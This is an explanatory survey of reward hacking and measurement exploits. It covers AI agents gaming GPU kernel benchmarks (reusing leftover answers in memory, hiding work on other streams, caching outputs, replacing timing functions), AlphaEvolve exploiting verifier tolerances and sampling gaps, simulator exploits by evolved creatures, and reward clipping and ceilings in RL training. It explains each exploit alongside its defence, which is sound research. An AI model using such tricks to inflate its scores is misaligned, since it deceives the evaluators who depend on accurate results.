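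Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks, lists a memory exploit among the common ones. The grader runs the reference program, whose answer remains in the GPU's memory after the program has finished. The new kernel then receives the same block of memory for its output, so the correct answer is already there even if the kernel does nothing. The grader compares the reference answer with itself, finds no difference and records a very short time. The timer measures that time correctly, but the correctness check is faulty. Filling the output memory with some other value before running the kernel would expose the exploit.

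### Work outside the timed interval

Other exploits do the required work, but outside the period being timed. They depend on how a GPU receives its instructions. The computer's main processor puts kernels into a queue, called a stream, and carries on without waiting for the GPU to run them. To time a kernel, a grader usually puts one marker into the stream before the kernel and another after it. The GPU records when it reaches each marker, and the grader takes the difference as the running time.

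A GPU can run several streams at once. If the submitted code sends its real work to a second stream, the first stream has almost nothing to do between the two timing markers, so the GPU passes both within perhaps 0.01 ms even though the calculation takes 5 ms. The calculation may still finish before the grader checks the output, in which case the answer is correct. If the reference takes 10 ms, the grader measures a speed-up of 1,000 instead of the true 2.

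*SOL-ExecBench* found agents that hid work on other GPU streams and others that handed it to background CPU threads. A more intricate case involved a CUDA graph, a recording of GPU operations that a program can replay. The kernel did the calculation and filled the output with the right answer while the grader was making the recording, but the recording did not include the calculation, so every timed replay was empty. This happened because the code did not pass the right stream to the kernel, which an honest programmer could also forget to do.

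The usual remedy is to make the grader wait for all of the GPU's work to finish before stopping the clock. *SOL-ExecBench* does this and also counts the active threads. It limits submissions to one stream, even though some honest programs run faster with several. *SOL-ExecBench* justifies this limit on the grounds that the large-language-model kernels it targets typically gain little from extra streams.

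An agent can also exploit the fact that graders run a kernel many times to get a reliable average. The kernel can calculate the answer once, store it and return the stored copy in all later runs. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports speed-ups of more than 1,000-fold from early experiments in which kernels could do this and still pass the correctness checks. In response, the researchers added rules against such tricks to every agent's instructions, which may discourage cheating but doesn't improve the measurement.

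Changing the inputs before each timed run is a stronger defence, but only if the grader also checks the output of each timed run. If it checks only before the timing starts, a kernel can return an output it computed for earlier inputs, undetected. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* reports closing an exploit of this type in one of its tasks by refilling the inputs and checking the output at every timed call.

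Some agents in *SOL-ExecBench* recognised repeated inputs by their memory address, so the benchmark now moves the data by 256 bytes before each run. It also requires the output to be an ordinary PyTorch tensor (an array of numbers), because some agents had returned a special object that delayed the calculation until the grader compared it with the reference answer, after the timer had stopped.

In all of these cases, the timer correctly measures the interval between its start and its stop. Some agents have also tampered with the timer itself. Python allows a program to replace a function while it is running, so submitted code that runs in the same process as the grader can replace the function that reports the elapsed time with one that returns any number. *SOL-ExecBench* guards against this by comparing the memory addresses of the important timing functions before and after each run.

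*RealisticTritonBench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels written in the Triton language, runs the timing program in a separate process that the kernel cannot reach. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, rejects a run if the timing functions can no longer be trusted.

None of the GPU exploits here pushed a timer past its measuring range. A true running time of 5 ms is easy to measure. A range fault would occur if, for example, a timer with 0.5-microsecond steps rounded a 0.2-microsecond kernel down to zero, making the speed-up infinite. The table lists the Asterix rollover alongside the other cases.

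| Case | What goes wrong | Range fault? | Timer tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix passes a million points | The score rolls over and the reader subtracts | Yes | No |
| Q*bert's blinking cubes | The game awards points it should not | No | No |
| Kernel finds the old answer in memory | The correctness check compares the answer with itself | No | No |
| Work on a second stream | The timed interval misses the work | No | No |
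| Stored output | The kernel does the work once and the grader times it many times | No | No |
| Replaced timing function | The reported time is invented | No | Yes |

Agents can also cheat when the timing is accurate. *Kevin* (2025) describes a language model, trained by reinforcement learning to write CUDA kernels, that sometimes copied the reference program. The copy gives the right answer and takes about as long as the original, so its speed-up is correctly measured as about 1, but the model earns credit for a correct kernel that it did not write. The researchers added strict rules to catch such copies.

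### The shortest possible time

Although the false times are not range faults, a range check can catch many of them, because physics sets a lower limit on how long a calculation takes. A GPU has to read its input from memory and write its output back, and it can move only so many bytes per second. It also has a maximum rate of arithmetic. The *SOL-ExecBench* formula takes whichever of the two needs more time:

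shortest time = max(arithmetic operations / operations per second, bytes moved / bytes per second)

One of the benchmark's tasks, part of a language model called Jamba, has to move about 126 megabytes. The NVIDIA B200 GPU has a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, so the data movement alone takes at least

126,000,000 / 8,000,000,000,000 = 0.00001575 seconds

or about 0.016 ms. This assumes that the kernel reads each input once, writes each output once and keeps everything else on the chip. The task also requires about 427 arithmetic operations for each byte, or 54 billion in total. *SOL-ExecBench* puts the time for these at about 0.06 ms, so arithmetic sets the limit here.

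The minimum run time also limits the speed-up. If the reference took 0.6 ms, no kernel that did all of this work could be more than 10 times as fast. A speed-up of 1,000 would require a time of 0.0006 ms. Moving the data alone would take about 26 times as long as that, so a grader can reject this result without knowing how the agent produced it.

But a false time can lie above the limit. Suppose a kernel is meant to rescale an array of numbers but copies a stored answer instead. It reads one array and writes another of the same size, just as a legitimate kernel would. If memory bandwidth sets the limit, the copy will look like an almost perfect kernel. The limit also can't be used to detect a kernel that hides only part of its work. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* instead compares the scores that agents can see and optimise with their results on real tasks that the researchers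 hold back, which can reveal a false gain of any size.

A kernel can also beat the calculated limit without cheating. *SOL-ExecBench* bases its limits on the shapes of the arrays, not their values, so it can miss legitimate shortcuts. For example, multiplying a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by a diagonal matrix of the same size takes about 137 billion operations by the ordinary method, but a kernel that skips the zeros that make up nearly all of the diagonal matrix needs only about 17 million multiplications. Data left over from an earlier run can also let a kernel beat the limit. If the input is still in the GPU's fast on-chip memory, the kernel doesn't have to fetch it from the slower main memory, and the bandwidth limit no longer applies. The benchmark clears the on-chip memory before every timed run to prevent this.

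*SOL-ExecBench* also uses the limit to replace the speed-up with a score that normally lies between 0 and 1. If T is the kernel's time, B the time of a good existing kernel and L the shortest possible time, the score is

(B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L))

If L = 50 and B = 100 microseconds, a kernel that takes 100 microseconds scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit of 50 scores 1. This score is a better measure of the remaining room for improvement than the speed-up is. In the benchmark's tests, the speed-up over PyTorch barely correlated with how close a kernel came to the limit (r = 0.10 on logarithmic scales). A kernel could be 10 times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than 10 times as long as necessary.

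The new score also reduces the reward from exploits, as long as T stays at or above L. Below L, the formula no longer works. With the same L and B, a false time of 25 microseconds scores 2, and a time of zero causes division by zero. If B is 80 instead, the division by zero happens at 20 microseconds, and a time of 10 microseconds scores −3. If T, B and L are all equal, the score is 0/0, which is NaN.

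The benchmark's designers therefore treat a time below the calculated limit, L, as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the limit, and they stop accepting new submissions for a task once B gets very close to L. They also tried clipped versions of the score. Clipping at 1 would have kept every score in range but given an impossible time the same score as a perfect kernel.

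## How do searches exploit rounding, tolerances and very small numbers?

A timer with 0.5-microsecond steps can't distinguish a 0.2-microsecond kernel from one that takes no time. An instrument's resolution is the smallest difference it can register. If a smaller difference matters to the designer, a search may be able to gain reward from it.

Floating-point numbers have a limited resolution too. The 64-bit format keeps about 16 significant digits, so the next number after 1 is roughly 1 + 2.2 × 10^−16, and adding 1 to 10^16 leaves it unchanged. A single rounding error is usually harmless, but a search can exploit these errors when thousands of them add up in the same direction, or when a programmer loosens a check to allow for them. Simulators also have a limited resolution in time, because they calculate the state of their world only at intervals.

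### Free energy in simulated physics

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of connected blocks and selected them for swimming, walking or jumping. Lehman and colleagues report that some swimmers moved at unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. The simulator used Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant during each time step. The resulting errors were small for ordinary movements but accumulated for fast ones, and the creatures gained energy from them.

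A limb on a frictionless spring shows why twitching pays. If it swings f times per second, its energy should stay constant, but Euler's method multiplies the energy at every time step of h seconds by

1 + (2πfh)^2

With a time step of 0.001 seconds, a limb that swings once per second gains about 4% in energy each second. A limb that swings ten times per second gains 0.4% per step, so after one second it has 51 times its starting energy. Sims's creatures had muscles and moved through water, so their energy gains would have been different, but the error grows with speed in the same way.

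Sims's published system uses a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the time step. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims points to a video with outtakes of the creatures cheating in unexpected ways. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* describes a re-implementation of Sims's work on ordinary PCs and warns of pitfalls in ready-made physics engines.

In a later exploit, evolved robots changed the simulator's time step. *Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) describes soft robots evolved from small cubes, typically in a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. Some cubes expanded and contracted by 20%, like muscles, and fitness was the distance the robot travelled in ten cycles. Lehman and colleagues report that in Cheney's work on soft robots, the simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for bodies with fewer cubes, which it estimated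 to be more stable. Evolution produced robots of only a few cubes. During the long steps, their lowest cubes sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cubes out with a corrective force, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

Suppose a cube moves down at 1 metre per second. In a step of 1 millisecond it can sink at most 1 mm into the ground before the simulator reacts, but in a step of 10 milliseconds it can sink 10 mm. If the force that pushes it back out works like a spring, the energy returned grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step can return 100 times as much energy. A real robot would have to use its own energy to compress the ground.

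Watching the robots might not have been enough to identify the exploit, since *Unshackling Evolution* lists bouncing as one of several common ways of moving. Small bodies can also evolve without the exploit. One of the paper's experiments already rewarded small size, since a robot that used 400 of the 1,000 possible cubes had its distance multiplied by 0.6. The researchers eventually patched the simulator by raising the minimum body size, adding damping on contact with the ground and changing how the simulator chose the time step.

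In both cases, the creatures did travel that far in the simulation, and the fitness function measured the distance correctly. The reward was false because the simulation didn't match the real physics it was supposed to represent. Running the same creature again with a shorter time step can expose this. A creature that moves in a physically realistic way should cover a similar distance, but for the limb that swings ten times per second, halving the step reduces the energy gain from 51-fold to about 7-fold. Halving the step also doubles the number of steps to calculate.

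### Packing 26 circles

Designers sometimes make a check less precise on purpose to allow for rounding errors. Suppose two circles have radii of 0.1 and 0.2 and their centres are 0.3 apart, so they just touch. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, which is greater than 0.3, so a strict verifier reports an overlap. Programmers therefore often accept overlaps up to some small tolerance.

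A popular test for mathematical search programs is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. If the verifier accepts overlaps of up to 0.000001, a program can take a correct packing and increase every radius by 0.0000005 without moving any circle. Circles that touched each other then overlap by exactly the permitted amount, and circles that touched the edge of the square extend 0.0000005 beyond it. The sum of the radii rises by 26 × 0.0000005 = 0.000013.

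Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, compare the best reported totals:

| Source of the packing | Sum of radii | Lead over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.634 | |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586276 | 0.00186276 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.63598283 | 0.00012007 |
| ThetaEvolve | 2.63598308 | 0.00000025 |

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps those that score well. ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, and ThetaEvolve work similarly, and ThetaEvolve can also train its language model with the score as the reward. The false gain of 0.000013 is 52 times ThetaEvolve's lead over ShinkaEvolve, so a correct packing with ShinkaEvolve's total could set the record just by using up the tolerance.

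AlphaEvolve's verifier allowed no overlap, ShinkaEvolve's allowed 0.0000001 and ThetaEvolve's allowed 0.000001. Wang and colleagues treat the versions with and without a tolerance as separate tasks, and they shrink the radii to make their packings strictly valid. Taking 0.000001 off each radius removes every permitted overlap and lowers the sum of the radii by 0.000026. That is less than ThetaEvolve's lead of about 0.00012 over AlphaEvolve, so that lead is real. Its lead over ShinkaEvolve is too small for this argument to show whether it is real.

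A difference of 0.000013 is only about 0.0005% of the total reward, but it matters here because competing results now differ in the later decimal places. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) test AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and note that further gains in circle packing depend largely on how much computing someone is willing to use.

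A search can be given the tolerance in its instructions. *SpecEvo* (2026), on another search system that uses language models, gives an example of guidance for packing 21 circles in a rectangle. The guidance is to keep the centres apart by at least the sum of the radii "minus the tolerance, as the validator requires", and a model that follows it exactly will produce overlapping circles.

Some scoring rules subtract a penalty for overlap instead of setting a limit. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns that the system may ignore a constraint if doing so raises the score. Suppose a packing of 26 circles has 60 points where two circles touch, and the score is the sum of the radii minus 0.1 times the total overlap. Increasing every radius by a small amount d adds 26d to the sum and 120d to the overlap, but the added overlap lowers the score by only 12d.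 The program should therefore let the circles overlap. With a weight of 1, the added penalty would be 120d and the score would fall. Google Cloud recommends a much larger weight. ThetaEvolve instead gives a score of −0.1 to any packing its verifier rejects, however small the excess overlap.

A tolerance should be sized for the errors it has to let through. In *Autonomous Optimization of Numerical Algorithms by an AI Agent* (2026), an agent tries to speed up software for simulating atoms, and its code must match the original results to an absolute tolerance of 10^−10 and a relative tolerance of 10^−9. Adding 64-bit numbers in a different order typically changes the result by far less than this, so harmless changes pass. Switching to 32-bit numbers causes errors of about one part in ten million, so the check blocks the lower-precision trick that was common among GPU kernels.

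### Gaps between the points a verifier checks

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One cause was verifiers that checked a condition at only some of the infinitely many points where it had to hold. For example, suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, but a verifier tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function (x − 0.05)^2 − 0.001 is positive at every test point but negative at 0.05.

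In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve had to propose a function that scored well on a formula involving integrals, which are areas under curves. Mathematicians had already proved that the best possible score lay between 0.37 and 0.411. When AlphaEvolve could choose any function, it always eventually found a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical integration and scored impossibly high. In an extreme case, a program that estimates an area from 100 sample points would calculate an area of 1 for a function that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else, although the true area is 0. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, because the areas under them can be calculated directly from the heights of the steps.

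Another problem was to find how few triangles a network can contain for a given density of connections. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks. The verifier plotted each network's triangle density against its connection density, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimise. But the true curve of minimum values bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible and got a smaller area than the proven optimum.

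A network with a connection density of 1/2 can avoid triangles entirely, while at 2/3 the minimum triangle density is 2/9, or about 0.222. The straight line between these points gives 0.133 at a connection density of 0.6, which is below the true minimum of about 0.142. The repaired verifier uses a known limit on how fast the curve can rise to calculate an upper bound on the minimum. With only those two points, the bound at 0.6 is 0.222. AlphaEvolve can lower this bound only by finding better networks, so a gap in the data now makes the score worse. With this rule, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

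AlphaEvolve exploited a similar loophole in a geometry problem. It was searching for a polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. An early verifier accepted distances that agreed to high precision, so AlphaEvolve put many vertices in almost the same place. The scoring rule that Georgiev and colleagues describe divides the error by the square of the shortest side. If two neighbouring vertices are a millionth of the polygon's diameter apart, this multiplies the error by a trillion.

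Georgiev and colleagues also asked AlphaEvolve to arrange infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 so that each touched all the others. Nearly parallel cylinders can come closest to each other very far from the origin, where floating-point numbers are widely spaced. At a distance of 10^16, the gap between neighbouring 64-bit numbers is 2, the same as the cylinders' diameter. The verifier therefore required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100. For seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve reduced the total squared error to around 10^−23. For eight, it never got below 0.003, which they took as a hint that seven is the maximum. A verifier that accepted any error below 0.01 would have counted the eight-cylinder result as a solution to an open problem.

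In 2026, an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude, had the same kind of problem during a search for a polyhedron with only one stable and one unstable position of balance. Claude designed and ran most of the search, while the human author reviewed summaries. *An explicit mono-monostatic polyhedron* (2026) reports that the optimiser produced a false solution that passed the sanity checks before it found a real polyhedron. The false solution was an unbounded, broken shape, for which the floating-point program's count of balance positions was meaningless. The number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2 for any convex polyhedron, but it was −15 for this shape. Checking this number requires only whole numbers, so there is no tolerance to exploit.

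### Exact and interval arithmetic

Exact arithmetic removes the need for a tolerance by storing each number as a fraction of two whole numbers. One tenth plus two tenths is then exactly three tenths, and the touching circles pass. A square root often can't be written as a fraction, so the verifier compares squared distances. Two circles with centres (x1, y1) and (x2, y2) and radii r1 and r2 do not overlap if

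(x1 − x2)^2 + (y1 − y2)^2 ≥ (r1 + r2)^2

Checking that 26 circles fit in a square without overlapping takes 325 comparisons between pairs of circles and 104 with the sides of the square, which is very little work for a computer. A packing from a floating-point search may fail this check by a tiny amount because its coordinates are rounded. Shrinking each radius by 10^−12 will usually fix this, and it reduces the sum of the radii by only 2.6 × 10^−11.

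Exact fractions become very slow to work with in long calculations, because they grow. Squaring a fraction with a 16-digit denominator can give one with 32 digits, and after ten squarings the denominator can have more than 16,000. This is usually too slow for a search that tries millions of candidates. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) describes a common compromise for optimisation problems with linear constraints, which is to search in floating-point arithmetic and then check the result in exact fractions. The polyhedron project did something similar, and its exact check takes only minutes.

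*NeuralCert* (2026) uses the same division of labour in a search for mathematical bounds. An early version gave 32.0000887 instead of 32 because the program had shifted a matrix by one column. A tolerance of 0.0001 would have hidden the error. Tests that reproduced published values missed it, but tests of the calculation's internal structure caught it. Exact arithmetic doesn't protect against mistakes in the verifier's logic. In the polyhedron project, the agent asked independent copies of itself to refute the result, and had to repair three faults in the verifier before the proof was sound.

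Interval arithmetic often takes less computation than exact fractions. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit that are certain to contain the true value, always rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The verifier accepts a pair of circles only if the smallest possible distance between their centres is at least as large as the largest possible sum of their radii. If the distance is between 0.29999 and 0.30001 and the sum is between 0.30000 and 0.30002, the circles might overlap, so the verifier rejects them.

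Interval arithmetic can lead a program to reject correct answers, especially after a long calculation, because the intervals tend to widen. If x lies between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is 0, because it doesn't keep track of the fact that both numbers are the same. A programmer can often rewrite the formula or split the interval into smaller pieces, though this takes more work.

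A theorem can sometimes turn an approximate answer into an exact one. To show that 593 spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions without overlapping, Georgiev and colleagues needed a total overlap below about 10^−20, because simple mathematical results then guarantee that an exact arrangement exists nearby. This threshold is also a tolerance, but a proof justifies its size. Proofs can take a lot of computing time, though. Earlier researchers' rigorous proofs of two solutions for seven touching cylinders took about four months and one month of processor time. AlphaEvolve reached its approximate solution in two hours, but that solution still needed a proof.

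*Automating Idealness Proofs for Binary Programs with Application to Rectangle Packing* (2026) warns that a solver can "exploit its feasibility tolerances" and produce a false solution. No solver in exact fractions was available for the quadratic constraints in its method, so the paper uses a large safety margin and acknowledges that this weakens the proof. Another approach is to search only among objects that a computer can represent exactly. To count how often points lie on lines, Georgiev and colleagues restricted the points to whole-number coordinates and the lines to fractional slopes and intercepts. This made the check exact but excluded some arrangements that might have been better.

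### Underflow that did useful work

Rounding can also help a program do its intended task. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), by Jakob Foerster, describes a neural network that used underflow to recognise handwritten digits.

A neural network usually alternates between linear layers, which multiply their inputs by weights and add them up, and nonlinear functions, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the nonlinear functions, extra layers don't expand what the network can compute, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Foerster's network had only linear layers, so in theory it could compute no more than a single layer could.

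However, the computer's arithmetic was not quite linear. In the 32-bit format, the smallest positive number with full precision is 2^−126, or about 1.2 × 10^−38. Many computers can store smaller numbers with fewer digits, but most operations in TensorFlow, the software Foerster used, rounded them to zero. Matrix multiplication did not, so a layer could multiply its inputs to produce one of these smaller numbers, which the next operation would round to zero.

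Suppose that a layer adds two inputs, each of which is either 0 or 0.6m:

| First input | Second input | True sum | Sum after underflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6m | 0 | 0.6m | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6m | 0.6m | 0 |
| 0.6m | 0.6m | 1.2m | 1.2m |

The result is nonzero only if both inputs are. No linear formula can do this, even with a constant added, because one that gives zero in the first three rows must also give zero in the fourth. Later layers can combine many of these results to detect more complex patterns.

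To train the network this way, Foerster scaled the numbers inside it down by a factor of 2^125 so that they fell in the right range. Backpropagation, the usual training method, uses the network's formulas to calculate how each weight affects the result, but those formulas don't include the rounding. Foerster therefore used an evolution strategy, as in the Q*bert experiment. It relies only on measured scores, so it can respond to effects the formulas leave out.

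| Training method | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 94% | 92% |
| Evolution strategy with very small numbers | more than 99% | 96.7% |

The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so mistakes fell from about 800 to 330. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the nonlinearities. *Non-linearities in floating point arithmetic* (2025) describes a later experiment that also exploited rounding to train a network with a mathematically linear activation function.

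In Foerster's experiment, the task was to label digits correctly, and the network did label more of them correctly, including digits it had not seen in training. The rounding took place inside the network, and the program that counted its correct answers worked normally. The reward was therefore uncorrupted, because the true and observed rewards, in the terms of Everitt and colleagues, were the same.

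The network would probably lose much of its advantage on a computer that kept the very small numbers, just as Sims's swimmers lost theirs when the simulator became more accurate. Unlike the swimmers, which were supposed to obey the physics of real water, the network only had to work on the computer that ran it. But if a designer needed a truly linear network, perhaps because it is easier to analyse, rewarding accuracy alone would be a mistake, because the measured accuracy could be right even though the network wasn't linear.

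## What does a learner do when its reward has a ceiling?

Designers often saturate a reward on purpose by clipping it to a fixed range, usually to keep training stable.

### Clipping in Atari games

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used the same network design and settings for seven Atari games. The network predicted how much future reward each possible action would bring, and the training algorithm corrected it according to the size of its errors. But Atari games score on very different scales. Winning a rally in Pong adds 1 point, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can add 1,600, so settings that suit Pong may produce corrections that are far too large in Ms. Pac-Man.

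During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. They evaluated the trained networks on the real game scores. The networks outscored all earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, explain that the scale of rewards matters because doubling them quadruples the corrections to a network's lower layers. Rewards 1,600 times as large would make those corrections about 2.6 million times as large. Across 57 games, the typical size of the corrections varied by more than six orders of magnitude without reward clipping and by almost four with it.

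Stable-Baselines3 still clips rewards by default for Atari games, as shown in *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*. The code adds up the rewards from four frames and then keeps only the sign of the total, so two prizes collected within those frames count as one.

### Ten small prizes or one large one

Suppose a player has time for one of two routes. One has ten prizes worth 10 points each, and the other has a single prize worth 1,000. The real totals are 100 and 1,000, but if each reward is clipped to a maximum of 1, the totals become 10 and 1. A learner trained on the clipped rewards will choose the small prizes and give up 900 points.

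Clipping makes the learner maximise how often it is rewarded instead of how much. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw, where knocking down one pin earns the same clipped reward as knocking down all ten. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that a Ms. Pac-Man agent with clipped rewards treated ghosts and pellets alike, while one with unclipped, rescaled rewards hunted the ghosts and scored higher.

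Clipping rewards can also improve play. In Time Pilot, the agent with rescaled rewards quickly shot a mothership, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The agent with clipped rewards shot at anything that moved, and this safer strategy earned more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the short horizon of both agents, which gave little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away.

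*Return-based Scaling* (2021) observes that collecting many rewards regardless of size happens to suit the design of many Atari games. Good results with reward clipping in Atari are therefore weak evidence for using it elsewhere. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that clipping can hide important trade-offs in applications such as healthcare or drone control.

### Rescaling instead of clipping

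Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art, a method that keeps the differences between rewards but changes their scale. It takes each of the network's training targets, which is a reward plus the predicted value of what follows, subtracts a running mean, and divides the result by a running standard deviation.

Changing the scale would normally change the network's existing predictions. If the network outputs 2 and the scale is 10, the prediction is 20, but raising the scale to 100 would make it 200. Pop-Art prevents this by dividing the weights of the last layer by ten at the same time, so that the output becomes 0.2 and the prediction stays at 20.

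With Pop-Art, the typical size of the corrections varied by less than two orders of magnitude across the 57 games. It scored at least as well as clipping in 32 of them. The median improvement was 0.4 percentage points, where 100% is human performance, but the mean was 34 points because a few games improved dramatically. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent with Pop-Art learned all 57 games and reached a median of 110% of human performance with clipping and 101% without it. An agent without Pop-Art barely reached 60% with clipping and was close to 0% without it.

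Pohlen and colleagues instead compress the predicted total with the function

h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

This reduces large values much more than small ones but never changes their order. The table applies each method to the two routes, ignoring any discount for later rewards. For Pop-Art, the two totals are taken as the only targets, so the mean is 550 and the standard deviation is 450.

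| Method | Ten prizes of 10 | One prize of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Real points | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clip each reward at 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Rescale the totals (Pop-Art) | −1 | 1 |
| Compress the totals | 10.0 | 40.6 |

Compressing each reward separately would not be safe, because ten prizes of 10 would together be worth 24.2, more than the 23.0 for a single prize of 400. Even compressing the totals can change the best strategy when outcomes depend on chance. Pohlen and colleagues' proof that the best strategy stays the same covers only environments without chance. A certain 100 points compresses to 10.0, while an even chance of 250 points or nothing averages 8.7 after compression, although it averages 125 points before it.

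Neither method caps the reward, so a false reading can still do a lot of damage. Suppose that Pop-Art's targets have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each new target has a weight of 0.0001 in the running averages, and one false reading of a million arrives. The rescaled target cannot exceed 100, which limits the immediate correction. But the standard deviation jumps to about 10,000, which shrinks ordinary differences between targets by the same factor. This effect takes about 184,000 further updates to fade, whereas clipping would have turned the false reading into 1.

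### What a cap can and cannot stop

The main safety argument for a ceiling is that it limits the reward from any one false reading. Suppose an honest attempt earns 1 point, while a trick earns nothing except once in 1,000 attempts, when it causes an overflow that registers as a million points. The trick earns 1,000 points on average. With a cap of 10 points, it averages 0.01, which is less than the honest attempt earns. In the earlier example of 99 kernels with a speed-up of 1 and one with a false speed-up of 1,000, capping each speed-up at 5 reduces the average from almost 11 to 1.04.

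*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists reward capping as a possible defence against reward hacking. According to the paper, a cap can prevent strategies that have a small chance of an extreme reward, but it can't prevent a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. The robot's false reward is no larger than the reward for a clean room, so no cap can remove it without also removing the reward for actually cleaning.

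*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* adds that designers may need to cap the total reward instead of the reward at each step. If the robot earns 1 point for every step in which it sees no dirt, it can close its eyes and earn 1,000 points in 1,000 steps without exceeding a cap of 1 per step. A cap on the total would limit it to, say, 100 points, but the robot could still earn all of them without cleaning anything. Clipping each reward would probably not have prevented the Q*bert exploit either, because the blinking cubes kept adding points.

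### Ceilings in preference training

Many language models learn from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Its scores often have no fixed maximum, and very high scores can be unreliable because the answers that get them resemble few of the reward model's training examples.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested ceilings on these scores in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google language model, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Another language model judged whether the new answers were better than those from before this training. Without a ceiling, the reward kept rising while the share of new answers that the judge preferred fell. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, which adjusts for answer length, this share was 0.1% after one pass through the training data, compared with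 the 50% expected if training had changed nothing.

Simply replacing every score above a fixed limit with that limit reduced the problem. Fu and colleagues recommend a smoother ceiling, which they call Preference As Reward (PAR). It compares the score r of the new answer with the score r_ref of a reference answer:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

The reward is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.88 when the new answer leads by 2, and 0.993 when it leads by 5. Increasing the lead from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.007, so the learner gains very little by raising an already high score. With PAR, the judge preferred the new answers 70.8% of the time.

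A moving ceiling may not help. One method in the comparison clipped each score to within one standard deviation of the running mean, and its result was 0%, probably because the mean rises as the model learns to earn higher scores, and the ceiling rises with it. If the mean goes from 0 to 20 and the standard deviation stays at 2, the ceiling goes from 2 to 22.

Fu and colleagues found that PAR had only a limited effect on the best result reached during training. Its main advantage is that the model stays good for longer, so it matters less exactly when training stops. The benefit was less evident on Qwen3-4B-Base, where ordinary training did not collapse.

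PAR also made less difference with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. Fu and colleagues attribute this to PPO's critic, a network that predicts future reward and becomes unstable when rewards are very large. GRPO has no critic. It also divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which already limits the effect of an extreme score. In a group of five answers, as in their experiments, no answer can be more than two standard deviations above the mean, however large its score.

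Limiting a reward can help even when no agent is exploiting it. In *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied agents whose reward comes from a network that is still learning. A common reward in this setting is based on the logarithm of a probability, which falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a small error in a low probability can change the reward enormously. Replacing it with a clipped linear reward made training faster and more stable.

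### What a ceiling hides

A ceiling also hides differences in quality among answers that reach it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors in scoring the best answers matter most, because training makes high-scoring answers much more common. In their model, training multiplies the probability of an answer with reward r by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where a smaller β means stronger optimisation. With β = 0.1 and the original model's answers spread evenly over rewards from 0 to 1, the top tenth grows to about 63% of all answers.

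If a cap gives all of the top tenth the same reward, even the strongest optimisation can't favour the best of them, so the average quality approaches 0.95 instead of 1. With a cap at 0.5, it approaches 0.75.

Zhang and colleagues studied rewards based on rubrics, which are weighted lists of criteria. Two answers that meet every criterion both score 1, even if one is much better. To separate them, a language model compares two of the best answers and adds criteria that capture the difference. Training with rubrics refined on several varied pairs of strong answers raised the win rate against a comparison model from 31.3% to 39.7% on general questions and from 21.7% to 34.4% on medical ones. To keep the standard consistent, they used the same language model to write the rubrics and judge the answers, so these win rates do not show whether people would agree with its judgments.

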